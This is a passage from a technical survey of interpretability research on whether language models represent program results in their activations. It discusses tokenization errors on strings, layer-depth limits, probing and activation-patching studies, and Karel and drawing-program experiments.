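To separate the effect of strings from that of program structure, the paper used programs made of nested simple functions. A depth-2 program applies one function to the result of another, and a depth-5 program chains five. The string functions included rotating a string and adding a prefix. Accuracy on strings was 75% at depth 2, 58% at depth 3, 39% at depth 4 and 25% at depth 5. For seven other kinds of data, including lists, sets and numbers, it was 100% at depth 5.

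The paper used only ten programs for each of those seven kinds, too few to be sure of any one kind, but 70 correct answers out of 70 is very different from 25 out of 100. The string functions weren't hard individually, since the model had handled the selected ones correctly 95.3% of the time on average. If errors were independent, it should have got through five in a row about 79% of the time. Earlier functions evidently produced strings that made the later functions harder.

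The paper's explanation is tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. The same characters can be cut differently depending on what surrounds them. On its own, the two-character separator "-." is one token. In the string "a-.-.b", the tokenizer instead produces:

`a` `-` `.-` `.` `b`

The separator appears twice in this string, but never as its own token. To apply `rsplit`, a Python method that splits a string at a separator, the model must therefore use the spelling of its tokens to match characters across token boundaries. Code World Model got this case wrong. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had also traced many of their models' errors to difficulty picking out characters in strings. They note that list elements, by contrast, are separated by punctuation.

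Tokenization probably explains only some of the errors. *Debugging code world models* also rewrote the programs that the model had failed on, splitting nested expressions into separate lines and turning some string methods into loops over single characters. CRUXEval accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. Since only failed programs got a second attempt, the score could hardly have gone down. Still, the gain suggests that some errors came from values that the original trace didn't show. Even a full trace omits the steps within a line, which the model has to compute without writing them out. The same rewriting raised accuracy on the nested string programs by only three to five points.

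The choice of data type may therefore matter a lot in research on activations. Chen and colleagues' probing experiments, for instance, used programs whose answer is a single digit, so they did not cover the kind of data on which Code World Model fails most.

### Losing the place in a long run

Another test in *Debugging code world models* used only simple operations but many of them. Each program starts with five variables and shuffles their values again and again. With three variables, two such steps look like this:

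```python
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b, c = b, c, a     # 2, 3, 1
a, b, c = b, a, c     # 3, 2, 1
```

When Code World Model had to trace up to 128 shuffles and give the final values, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64. According to the paper, the model had usually written down the wrong shuffle but applied it correctly. In a trace, the model writes each line of code before predicting its effect. After dozens of similar lines, it would write one that did not come next in the program, which made every later state wrong.

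When the model received the correct command at each step and had to predict only the values, its accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. If one mistake makes everything after it wrong, that implies fewer than one error per thousand steps. The model could evidently keep track of the variables as long as it didn't also have to work out which command came next.

The model could do this because the trace lists all the values after every shuffle, so each prediction required only one rearrangement of numbers already in the trace. The 90% measures how reliably the model updates a written state. The same model might do far worse if it had to track the values through 128 shuffles in its activations.

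A full trace of a long loop can also use up the model's token limit before the program finishes. This happened on 0.8% of the CRUXEval programs and 4.1% of a set based on HumanEval.

### Why the number of layers matters

Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the current token and at earlier ones. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a forward pass can carry out, however long the program is. If each iteration of a loop needs the result of the previous one, a loop with enough iterations will exceed what a 64-layer model can compute in one pass.

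Writing a token lifts this limit because the token enters the first layer of the next forward pass. A value that took all 64 layers to compute then becomes the starting point for another 64. In the trace of `grow(1, 3)`, the model writes that the total is 2, and the next passes start from that value.

After each forward pass, only the generated token returns to the first layer. Later tokens can draw on earlier hidden states through attention, but only from a lower layer to a higher one. The thirty or so forward passes a model runs to write a thirty-token program therefore do not add up to one long calculation of the output unless the tokens record intermediate results, as a comment might. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this point to explain an older experiment in which writing a row of dots before answering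 gave models more forward passes but did not improve their answers.

Li and colleagues also prove several theorems about transformers that keep the same number of layers as their inputs grow longer. The results depend on how precisely the transformer stores numbers.

- If every number has a fixed number of bits, a transformer that writes no steps can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Deciding whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s is not among them.
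- If the number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the numbers have a fixed decimal point, the limit is a larger class, TC⁰. Its circuits can also use gates that take a majority vote. Li and colleagues leave open whether this limit holds for floating-point numbers of growing precision.
- If the transformer may write T steps, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, even with a fixed number of bits per number. Its hidden states need to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. In the proof, the model computes one gate per token and writes down the result.

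The shuffling test is based on a standard problem in this theory, combining a long sequence of permutations of five items. The problem is outside AC⁰, and Li and colleagues prove that it is also beyond a transformer limited to TC⁰, assuming TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. A transformer can solve it by writing out a number of steps proportional to the length of the sequence. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the problem, those that wrote out steps learned to solve it, while those that didn't mostly scored about 20%, which is what guessing among five options would give.

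The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also finds that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), adding a chain of thought helps little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, but helps more if it grows in proportion to the length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

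These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out a silent prediction for a particular short program. Many loops also need fewer sequential steps than they appear to. A model could square the numbers from 1 to 10 in parallel and then add them up. It could combine 128 permutations in seven rounds by repeatedly combining pairs. Sixty-four layers may well be enough for that, though training might not lead a model to do it.

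The limit also assumes that the model passes through its layers once per token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before they write anything. These extra sequential steps could in principle let a looped transformer simulate longer runs in its activations than an ordinary transformer with the same layers.

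## Is a program's result present in the activations when a model reads the program?

When a small open model reads a short program, researchers can often use a probe to recover the program's result from the model's hidden states before it answers. This works even for many programs that the model then gets wrong. These findings are hard to interpret because the probe may be detecting a number that already appears in the program, or information already available in the model's output probabilities.

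### Two readings of one hidden state

Chen and colleagues generated 24,300 short Python programs whose answers are single digits and tested 16 open models on them, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One of the programs, shortened and with most names changed, is:

```python
def advance(rounds, left, right):
    for _ in range(rounds):
        left, right = right, left + 1
    return left

answer = advance(4, 3, 4)
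# The value of answer is "
```

The pair (left, right) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the function returns 5, a digit that is not in the text. The prompt ends at the quotation mark, and the model has to give the answer as its next token. Chen and colleagues therefore read the hidden state at that mark after every layer, in two ways.

One was a linear probe, trained separately for each layer on other programs of the same type. If the probe picks 5, the answer is recoverable at that layer. The other was their test of moving the hidden state into a prompt without the code, which they adapted from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues' *Patchscopes* (2024). For layer 12 of a 28-layer model, it works like this:

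1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the hidden state at the quotation mark after layer 12.
2. Start a new run on a prompt that contains only the last line, which asks for the value.
3. After layer 12 of the new run, replace the hidden state at the quotation mark with the saved one, and let the remaining 16 layers finish.

If the remaining layers produce 5 without access to the code, they can get the answer from the moved state. But that state may not have held the finished answer, because later layers can add information of their own, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. A state that encoded "4, plus 1" might also pass the test.

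The shortened prompt also biases the model strongly towards the digit 1, even with no state moved into it. The most likely digit is typically about fifteen times as probable as the least likely. Chen and colleagues subtracted these baseline scores before reading off the answer. As a check, they kept the full prompt and instead blocked attention from the question to the code after a given layer. Accuracy rose across the layers in almost the same way as with the shortened prompt (a correlation of 0.978).

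Experiments on other tasks show why a probe alone can't establish that a model uses the information the probe reads. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read a bracket's nesting depth from tiny two-layer transformers, but deleting the directions the probes read had almost no effect on the models' predictions. The predictions depended instead on a single attention link to the most recent unclosed bracket. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The components of the hidden state most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as components chosen partly for how active they were.

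### How the answer develops across the layers

On average across the 16 models, the probe first gave the right answer 10% to 19% of the way through the layers, depending on the type of program. The first layer where both readings were right was 42% to 52% of the way through. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the 28-layer model that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the answer was recoverable for an average of 10.7 layers before it became usable.

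The early starting point is partly due to chance. Random guesses of a digit at each of 28 layers would be right at least once about 95% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so a probe gets fewer independent chances, but the first correct layer will still tend to come too early. To address this, Chen and colleagues counted an answer only if it was right for two or three layers in a row, and the average gap stayed at about ten layers.

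The probe's accuracy at the best single layer is less affected by luck. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it was 95.7% on programs that pass a value along unchanged and 72.2% on programs with nested function calls. The model itself answered about 77% of the first type correctly and fewer than a third of the second. The probe may have done better partly because the model failed to use information it had. But a probe trained on programs from the same generator can also learn which digits are common, or which digits in the text tend to be the answer. Probe accuracy averaged over the first 15% of layers was already between 20% and 72%, depending on the model and task, and the model can't have executed much of a program by then.

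Measured usability also depends on the test. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues moved states into a question about a variable called `x`, let the model choose any token, and did not subtract the baseline. States from the layer where both readings were first right produced the correct digit for only about 30% of programs, compared with 9% for states from two to eight layers earlier, so something still changes around that layer.

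### Where different programs go wrong

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. An answer counts as having become usable if both readings were right at the same layer. The table leaves out the 0.1% to 5.9% of programs of each type for which the probe was never right.

| Type of program | Became usable, final answer right | Became usable, final answer wrong | Never became usable |
|---|---|---|---|
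| Passing a value along | 70.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2% | 22.7% | 18.1% |
| Loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| Same loop written out line by line | 28.0% | 26.7% | 45.3% |
| Nested function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 43.4% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 38.2% |

Harder arithmetic mainly increased the share of cases in which the answer became usable and was then lost, from 25.4% with two steps to 47.5% with four. With deeper function calls, the answer was still recoverable but became usable less often. The share of programs whose answer became usable fell from about 79% with one level of calls to 40% with three.

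When the two readings were never both right at the same layer, the model's final answer was still right 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For these correctly answered programs, the moved-state test at the last layer gave the right digit only 28.4% of the time. In an ordinary run, the last layers can still get information from the code through attention, so one hidden state doesn't have to contain everything the model needs.

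A small test on 200 programs with two-digit answers suggests that longer results may not be settled before the model starts writing them. The ones digit was easier to decode when the correct tens digit was already in the model's context.

### When the model answers wrongly

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered 13,035 of the 24,300 programs wrongly, by the paper's counts. In 6,240 of these cases, or 48%, both readings had given the right digit at some earlier layer. Chen and colleagues traced 82 such cases, and in 65 of them the wrong digit permanently replaced the right one in the last six layers.

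They then tested whether the earlier state could still rescue the answer. They took the state from the layer where both readings were first right and mixed it into a layer slightly further on:

`new state = 0.7 × later state + 0.3 × earlier state`

This corrected an average of 47.8% of the wrong answers they sampled, but it also made some correct answers wrong. Among programs that the model had originally answered correctly, between 60% and 96% stayed correct, depending on the type. The researchers had also used the known answer to choose which layer to copy from, so the copied state was bound to favour the right digit. The experiment shows that the earlier state could have led to the right answer, but the method can't be used without already knowing the result.

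Chen and colleagues also built a score that doesn't require the true answer. The score is high when the probe and the moved-state test agree over the last quarter of the layers and the moved-state test strongly favours a few candidates there. Across all models and tasks, the score had an AUC of 0.850 for separating runs in which the answer became usable and stayed right from all other runs.

### Does the probe know more than the output shows?

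Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why these cases don't show that a model "knew" the answer but failed to give it. A model's output includes a score for every possible token, and its answer is only the token with the highest score. If the correct answer is 5 and the model gives 7 a probability of 45% and 5 a probability of 40%, it will answer 7, but 5 is a close second in the scores. A probe that recovers the 5 may have found only what was already in the output.

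In their counterexample, half the programs return 0 and half return 1. The model always gives the answer 0 a score of 0. It gives the answer 1 a score of −2 when the true result is 0, and −1 when the true result is 1. Since 0 always has the higher score, the model answers 0 every time and is wrong on every program that returns 1. A probe could get all of these programs right, but so could anyone who looked at the model's score for 1, which is −1 exactly when the result is 1.

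More generally, let Z be the true result, R the model's final hidden state, S its scores and Ẑ the answer it chooses. Then

`H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)`

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the quantity after the bar is known. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and each step can lose information but not add any. Hidden knowledge, in the sense of information missing from the output scores, would require R to reveal more about Z than S does. Comparing a probe with the model's chosen answer doesn't test this. Chen and colleagues classify a run as wrong by the digit the model chose, so their results are open to the same objection.

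Looking only at a model's errors adds to the impression of hidden knowledge, because the model's accuracy on those cases is zero by definition. A probe that is right 60% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the model's, will be right on 60% of the model's errors even if the model is more accurate overall.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's main result on code fits this explanation. They had six models track a variable's value through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the true one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random choice among the candidate values would. But the probe did not do better than the model's own scores in any of the six models. The recovered value was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. The paper describes these programs only briefly, so the multiples are hard to compare with those from other studies.

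Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared hidden states with output scores directly, using a task from *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) that involves words instead of code. Each prompt pairs several names with one-word jobs, adds distracting text, and then asks for one name's job. They trained one classifier on the final hidden state of a small model, Pythia-1.4B, and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible jobs. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the hidden-state classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the score classifier 18.1%. They found no sign that the hidden state contained information that the scores lacked, though with only 20 training examples per job they could have missed a modest amount.

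This objection applies when someone has asked the model for the result, because the model is then scoring possible answers. While writing a tool call, the model is scoring possible next pieces of code, so a probe that recovered the expected output at that point could reveal something the scores don't show.

### Values that already appear in the text

If a program contains the line `x = 8` and eventually returns 8, a probe that recovers 8 may only be detecting the value in that line. The right baseline is therefore a random choice among the values visible in the prompt, which can be much more accurate than a random choice among all possible values.

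Ravulapalli and Chadha used probes on four code models to predict the final value of a variable in real Python functions. In three of the models, the probes were 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among ten possible values. But they were only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as choosing at random among the values in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. The results therefore gave no clear evidence that the probes had found a computed value.

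On CRUXEval, the probes decoded the input in the prompt at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, but the program's output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. The models made only 7 to 12 errors, well below the researchers' minimum of 40, so this test gives little evidence about whether the output was present when a model answered wrongly. In a text task about the contents of boxes, probes recovered the original contents 54% to 87% of the time, but the contents after later changes at most 29% of the time.

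Ravulapalli and colleagues had seen a similar drop in their word task. When the prompt's pairings stayed fixed, probes recovered the right job on a model's errors an average of 19.6 percentage points more often than chance across 14 models. Pushing the hidden state towards the job the probe decoded raised accuracy by an average of 16.8 points in eight models. But when a later instruction replaced a pairing, the probe's accuracy on errors fell to near chance. Programs often replace values, as `total += 1` does, so the results with fixed pairings may not apply to code.

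When a test includes only programs whose output is absent from the text, many of the remaining outputs are easy to guess, such as `True`, an empty list or an empty string. A convincing test needs results that are absent from the text and varied enough to be hard to guess, as well as enough errors to study. Chen and colleagues' loop program meets the first condition because its answer, 5, appears nowhere in the prompt, but their programs that pass a value along unchanged don't meet it.

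### Following a value through a chain of assignments

Another approach is to change a value and see where the change has to be present to affect the answer. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with a small transformer of 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers. They trained it from scratch on programs of 16 assignments followed by a query. Without the irrelevant lines, one of the programs is:

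```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, which is 8 because `z` is `q`, `q` is `b` and `b` is 8. The trained model gets more than 99.9% of such programs right.

Wu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to find where the 8 is at each stage. They ran the model on the original program and on a copy with a different starting number, say `b = 3`. They then repeated the original run, but replaced the hidden state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the run on the altered copy. If the answer changes from 8 to 3, that hidden state was carrying the value. Repeating this for every token and layer shows the value's route through the model.

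Patching avoids the main weakness of probing because it shows that the copied state affects the output. The text of the patched run still contains `b = 8`, so an answer of 3 can only have come from that state.

In programs like this one, the value starts at the token "8". Attention in layers 6 and 7 copies it to the `b` in `q = b`. Attention in layers 7 to 9 then moves it to the `q` in `z = q` and on to the `z` in the query, and layer 11 moves it to the final colon, where the model answers. Each layer has eight attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and one head took part in two of these moves. This suggests the model reuses a general lookup step rather than learning a separate one for each position in the chain.

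Wu and colleagues also found 10 directions in the hidden state that encode numbers and 26 that encode variable names. Swapping only the number directions between runs changed the answer as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time.

Wu and colleagues trained probes on the same model to read the values of all 26 possible variables from the hidden state at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes recovered the right value for 30.9% of assigned variables and the complete set of values for only 8.9% of states. They conclude that the model tracks only what is needed to answer the query. But the query comes last, and activations can't depend on later tokens, so the model processes `q = b` without any information about whether `q` will be needed. It probably computes many values that turn out to be unnecessary and stores each one at the tokens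 of its own line. A probe at the end of a line would then miss the values stored at earlier lines.

### A shortcut that survived training

In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56%. This worked because the program generator favoured long chains of assignments, which tend to start near the top. The model learned to follow the assignments only later in training.

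The model kept using the shortcut even after it had learned the general method. When the answer is on the first line, the model moves the number almost directly to the final colon in the earliest layers, and patching it there changes the answer more than 80% of the time. When Wu and colleagues varied the length of the programs, accuracy on answers from the first line dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, but accuracy stayed high when the answer was further down. A model can therefore be right 99.9% of the time, and have the right value in its activations, without having followed the program.

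The general method is also not fully explained. The model was trained on chains of at most four assignments, but it stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 as long as the answer was not near the top. A 12-layer model could not do 13 successive lookups at one per layer. It may combine several links at once, or long chains may leave fewer irrelevant numbers that it could mistake for the answer. Even on chains of four, patching single hidden states traced the value only partway along the chain.

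### What carries over to larger models

Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that a transformer can pass a value from variable to variable within a single forward pass. Their model was trained only on these programs, so a large language model may do this differently. The answer to every query is a number copied from the text, so the experiment doesn't show how a model computes a new value.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, applied activation patching to four ordinary pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made small changes to each, such as replacing "even" with "odd" in a name or comment, so that the description no longer matched the code. Then they copied hidden states between paired versions of a function while the models predicted its output. A score of 1 means that a copied state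 shifted the model's preference fully to the other version's answer.

| Where the state was copied | Layer with the largest effect (median) | Largest effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Selected tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The information therefore moved from the changed token, through a few others, to the point where the model answered, much as it did in the small model. But that information was not always the result of running the code. When the description and the code disagreed, accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 points, and many of the wrong answers were the ones the description implied. An expected output that a probe recovers from a model's activations may be the one a function's name suggests rather than the one its code would produce.

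Chen and colleagues used patching to study computed values in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They compared loops with the same loops written out line by line, in cases where the model got the written-out version wrong. They copied the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the written-out run. This closed 82.6% of the gap between the two versions in the correct digit's score, so those layers clearly contributed to the difference, but it corrected only 13 of 70 answers.

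Chen and colleagues found that, among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, the share of programs for which the probe never found the answer fell from 10.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.4% at 14 billion. Larger models also generally got more programs right. Even in the largest models, answers still commonly became usable and were then lost.

There is less evidence about frontier models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's models, uses a method that lists the words a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. In one example, the list showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had noticed a bug in code it was reading. But a model could notice a bug without working out what the code would return. The method also reads only single tokens, so it would miss most of a longer output such as a list.

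## Does a model represent what its program will do while still writing it?

Unlike a model reading a finished program, a model that is still writing one must anticipate the rest of the code to predict the result. The most detailed experiment on this used a small model that writes programs for a simulated robot. The model's activations represent what the robot has done so far, but there is only slight evidence that they represent what later instructions will do. Experiments on larger, general-purpose models have mostly found plans for the code, or a rough version of what the prompt asks for, rather than the code's result.

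### A model that writes programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard used only five instructions from Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. There are no loops or branches, so a program's instructions run in order.

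The training data came from 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions, each run on five random 8×8 grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids and the five final grids, followed by the program, but not the intermediate grids. A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained from scratch to predict the next token in these texts.

Jin and Rinard tested the trained model on 10,000 new sets of grids, which they made from programs of 1 to 10 instructions. It wrote a program that produced all five final grids in 92.4% of cases, up from about 25% three quarters of the way through training.

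Suppose the robot starts facing east, and there is an obstacle one square east and two squares north of it. The model writes a program of three instructions:

| Instruction | Squares east, north | Direction | Obstacle ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0, 0 | east | no |
| `move` | 1, 0 | east | no |
| `turnLeft` | 1, 0 | north | no |
| `move` | 1, 1 | north | yes |

The probes had to predict the last three columns. For each instruction, Jin and Rinard averaged the hidden states from which the model chose it over all layers, producing one vector of 1,024 numbers. On these vectors they trained linear probes and probes with one and two hidden layers. Each probe's score is the cube root of the product of its accuracies on the three features.

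Jin and Rinard pair each vector with the robot's state after the chosen instruction has run, which affects what the scores mean. Even the "current" state depends on an instruction the model is only about to write.

The probes could also read the program's state after one to five instructions. The training texts showed final grids only for programs of six or more instructions, so the model can't simply have been recalling grids it had seen. The two-layer probe's accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one instruction to 62.9% after eight. Jin and Rinard see this as a sign that the model executes the program and accumulates errors. But early positions are also easier to guess, because four of the five instructions leave the robot on the same square.

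### Looking two instructions ahead

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two instructions further on:

| | Current state | Next state | Second-next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One-layer probe | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer probe | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Assuming no change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The bottom row shows how well one could predict the robot's future state by knowing its true current state and assuming that it stays the same. This assumption is often right because the marker instructions change none of the three features, a turn does not change the position, and a move does not change the direction.

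Of the six look-ahead scores, only the two-layer probe's 77.3 for the second-next state beats this baseline, and it does so by 1.7 points. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends placing a probe's score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

`share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)`

The probe scores 1.7 points above the no-change baseline, which is about 7% of the 24.4 points between that baseline and the maximum of 100. A score of 100 is possible in principle because the model always picks its most probable instruction, so the prompt determines the whole program. For the next state, the probe scores below the baseline. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies of language models in a similar way and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results.

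This comparison somewhat favors the baseline, however, because the baseline starts from the exact current state. A probe that read the current state as well as the two-layer probe did, and then predicted no change, would score roughly 0.823 × 0.839, or 69%, for the next state and 62% for the second-next. The actual scores were 79.2% and 77.3%. Jin and Rinard also note that the probes' scores fall more slowly than the baseline's. The activations therefore probably contain some information about later states, but that information may come from the prompt.

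### Giving the instructions new meanings

The probes might also have computed part of the result themselves, by reading the starting grids and a list of instructions from the hidden states and learning what each instruction does.

To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and hidden states but changed what the instructions mean. They ran the same programs under the new meanings, which gave new positions and directions. They then trained new probes to predict these from the old hidden states. If the hidden states hold only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. If they hold the robot's actual state, a new probe has to convert that state into a different one, which should be harder.

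One version swaps left and right. The other, which they call adversarial, reassigns all five instructions: `move` and `putMarker` now turn the robot left, `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right, and `turnRight` moves it forward. The example program then has these effects:

| Instruction | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (1, 0), east | (0, 0), north |
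| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (1, 0), south | (0, 0), east |
| `move` | (1, 1), north | (1, −1), south | (0, 0), north |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings:

| Probe and state | Original | Swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, current | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Linear, second-next | 60.1 | 54.3 | 52.6 |
| One-layer, current | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| One-layer, second-next | 72.5 | 69.1 | 59.1 |
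| Two-layer, current | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| Two-layer, second-next | 77.3 | 75.6 | 65.6 |

The control also revealed a misleading result from early in training, when the model answered every prompt with nine `pickMarker` instructions. Probes scored well because there was almost nothing to predict. They scored just as well with left and right swapped, so their high scores were not evidence that the model represented what its program would do.

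Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states represent what the instructions do. But the drops in score are small for the two-layer probe, the only one that beat the no-change baseline. It still scored 76.1 for the current state when every instruction had the wrong meaning, so it could evidently work out much of the state itself, or guess it well.

Jin and Rinard later identified two problems with their own control in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024). The final grids in the prompt show where the robot ended up under the original meanings, which helps the original probes but not the new ones. Reassigning all five instructions may also make the task harder, because the marker instructions, which originally left the robot's position and direction unchanged, now turn it. The extra difficulty probably matters most for look-ahead, since the robot's state changes more often. This could explain why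 the two-layer probe lost 11.6 points on the second-next state but only 6.2 on the current one.

They repeated the experiment with a model trained on one pair of grids per program. This time they gave the model random programs instead of letting it write its own, and replaced the final grid in the prompt with a copy of the starting grid. They also rotated meanings among only the three movement instructions. These are equally common in random programs, so the new task is as hard as the old one.

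For states after 6 to 10 instructions, the lengths at which the model had seen final grids in training, the two-layer probe scored about 51%, 15 points more than with the rotated meanings. For shorter and longer programs it scored about 58%, but this was only 7 points more than with the rotated meanings. A probe that had to learn the wrong meanings could therefore still get most of each score, and a higher score did not mean that the model represented the states better. Swapping only left and right made essentially no difference, probably because a probe can easily convert a path into its mirror image.

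The corrected control supports the claim that the model computes the effects of instructions. But the control used programs the model did not write, so it doesn't test whether the model predicts its own next instructions.

### The wanted result and the actual one

In the example above, before the model has written anything, the second-next state is the robot's final state, one square east and one north, facing north. The prompt already shows this state because it includes the grid the program is supposed to produce. A probe could therefore recover the state from information copied from the prompt, even if the model did not represent which instructions it was about to write.

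Such cases are common in programs this short. If lengths were evenly spread from 1 to 10, about 22% of all second-next states would be final states, which is easily enough to account for a 1.7-point advantage. Knowing the destination also narrows down where the robot is likely to go before it reaches the final state.

Knowing a program's intended result is different from predicting its actual result. The two were the same for the 92.4% of programs that were correct, so a probe that read only the intended result would usually have been right. The roughly 760 incorrect programs in the test set could show whether a probe recovers the grid in the prompt or the grid the faulty program produces, but Jin and Rinard's scores combine them with the correct programs.

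They did run one test with the wanted results removed. They replaced every final grid in the prompt with an empty one and made the model write the random program that had originally produced the grids, whatever it would have chosen itself. The two-layer probe's scores were:

| State of the robot | Model's own program, final grids shown | Random program, final grids blank |
|---|---|---|
| After all instructions already written | 85.6 | 82.5 |
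| Current (one instruction later) | 82.3 | 63.8 |
| Next | 79.2 | 56.7 |
| Second-next | 77.3 | 53.9 |

The first row barely changes, so the model doesn't need the wanted result to keep track of instructions already in the text. The scores in the later rows fall sharply. However, the test both removed the final grids and replaced the model's own program with a random one, so nothing in the text indicates which instruction comes next, and no model could predict it reliably. The drop shows only that the high look-ahead scores depended on the final grids, the model's freedom to choose its own instructions, or both, not that the model failed to anticipate its own programs.

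In a separate test with the final grids visible, forcing the model to write the random program also lowered the scores, especially for current and future states. This suggests that the model's activations partly reflect its own choice of instructions.

Ordinary requests for code vary in how much of the result they reveal. A request for the sum of the squares from 1 to 10 doesn't contain the answer, while a request for a function that passes certain tests often includes the expected outputs. Finding an expected output in the activations would be weak evidence that the model had predicted what its code does, particularly if the code has a bug.

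The robot experiment is also limited because every instruction runs exactly once, in the order the model writes it, so the model can update the robot's state as it goes. In a loop, one line may run a thousand times, and its final effect may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet. The model was also small and had learned only to write these programs. A general model has many other things to represent, and tracking a program's state may be less useful to it.

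### General models that write drawing programs

*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) came closer to separating the result a prompt asks for from the result the program produces. The researchers asked eight general-purpose open models, with 8 to 34 billion parameters, to write short programs that draw a picture on a 24×24 canvas. A prompt such as "a house on a hill" allows many different pictures, so each model responded to each prompt up to eleven times. The researchers divided the canvas into 36 cells and recorded how often a model's drawings reached each cell.

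They then ran each model on the prompts alone and trained linear probes to predict these frequencies before the model had written any code. In all eight models, the probes did better than a baseline that used only the words of the prompt.

For two of the models, Nedungadi and colleagues divided the layout into a shared part and a model-specific part. The shared part is the average layout drawn by the other seven models, which mostly reflects what the prompt implies. The specific part is the difference between that average and what the model tends to draw. The table gives R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

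| Model and part of the layout | From the prompt's words | From activations |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B, shared | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| GLM-4 32B, specific | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 27B, shared | 0.293 | 0.573 |
| Gemma 2 27B, specific | −0.029 | −0.005 |

The activations thus contained a rough version of the picture the prompt called for, but the probes did not detect how the model's own drawings would differ from it. Those differences were consistent enough that half of a model's drawings predicted them in the other half, and a probe could in principle have reached about 0.9. Still, a linear probe trained on at most 145 prompts might miss a real signal.

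The models seem to respond to what a partly written program has drawn so far. Nedungadi and colleagues cut programs off after the first drawing statement and added the model's own next statement, either unchanged or with new coordinates that put the shape in a part of the canvas the original had left empty. GLM-4 32B then drew something more in 43.8% of cases when the statement was unchanged and 84.6% when they had moved the shape. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 2.5% and 41.2%.

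A model that did not track where its shapes landed should have continued equally often in both cases. But the models might have been responding to unusual numbers in the code rather than to the picture. The experiment also did not change any activations directly. Smaller shifts, into areas that the original program filled later, had much weaker effects.

### Planned code and computed values

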